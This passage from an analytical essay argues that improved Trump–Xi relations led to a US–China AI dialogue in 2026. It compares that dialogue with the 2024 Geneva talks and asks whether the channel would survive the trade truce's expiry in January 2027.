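Most of the evidence suggests that better relations led to the AI talks. After Trump and Xi reached their truce in October 2025, both governments said they would continue to cooperate on AI. The AI dialogue began months later, within the trade consultations. By then the leaders had agreed on a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods and were extending their trade truce to January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

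The 2024 talks followed a similar course. Biden and Xi had agreed to them at a friendly summit in California in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva the following May, but by December the two countries were imposing new export restrictions on each other. The talks came after an improvement in relations and did not sustain it, which is what Gray would have expected.

The new talks could still be doing some good. The chip rule angered Beijing days before the Shenzhen summit, yet Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader, and both sides later spoke warmly of the relationship. AI talks may have given the two governments another reason to keep the quarrel over chips from spreading. But trade alone gave them strong reasons to do so. Trump wanted to sell more American farm products after his party's losses in the midterm elections, and China, as host, wanted a successful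 summit.

The channel will face a harder test if relations get worse. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". If American and Chinese officials still warn each other about runaway AI agents after the truce collapses or either man leaves office, the channel will have outlasted the good relations that produced it. It will have been little more than a product of those relations if one side stops answering, as states often do when they most need to talk.
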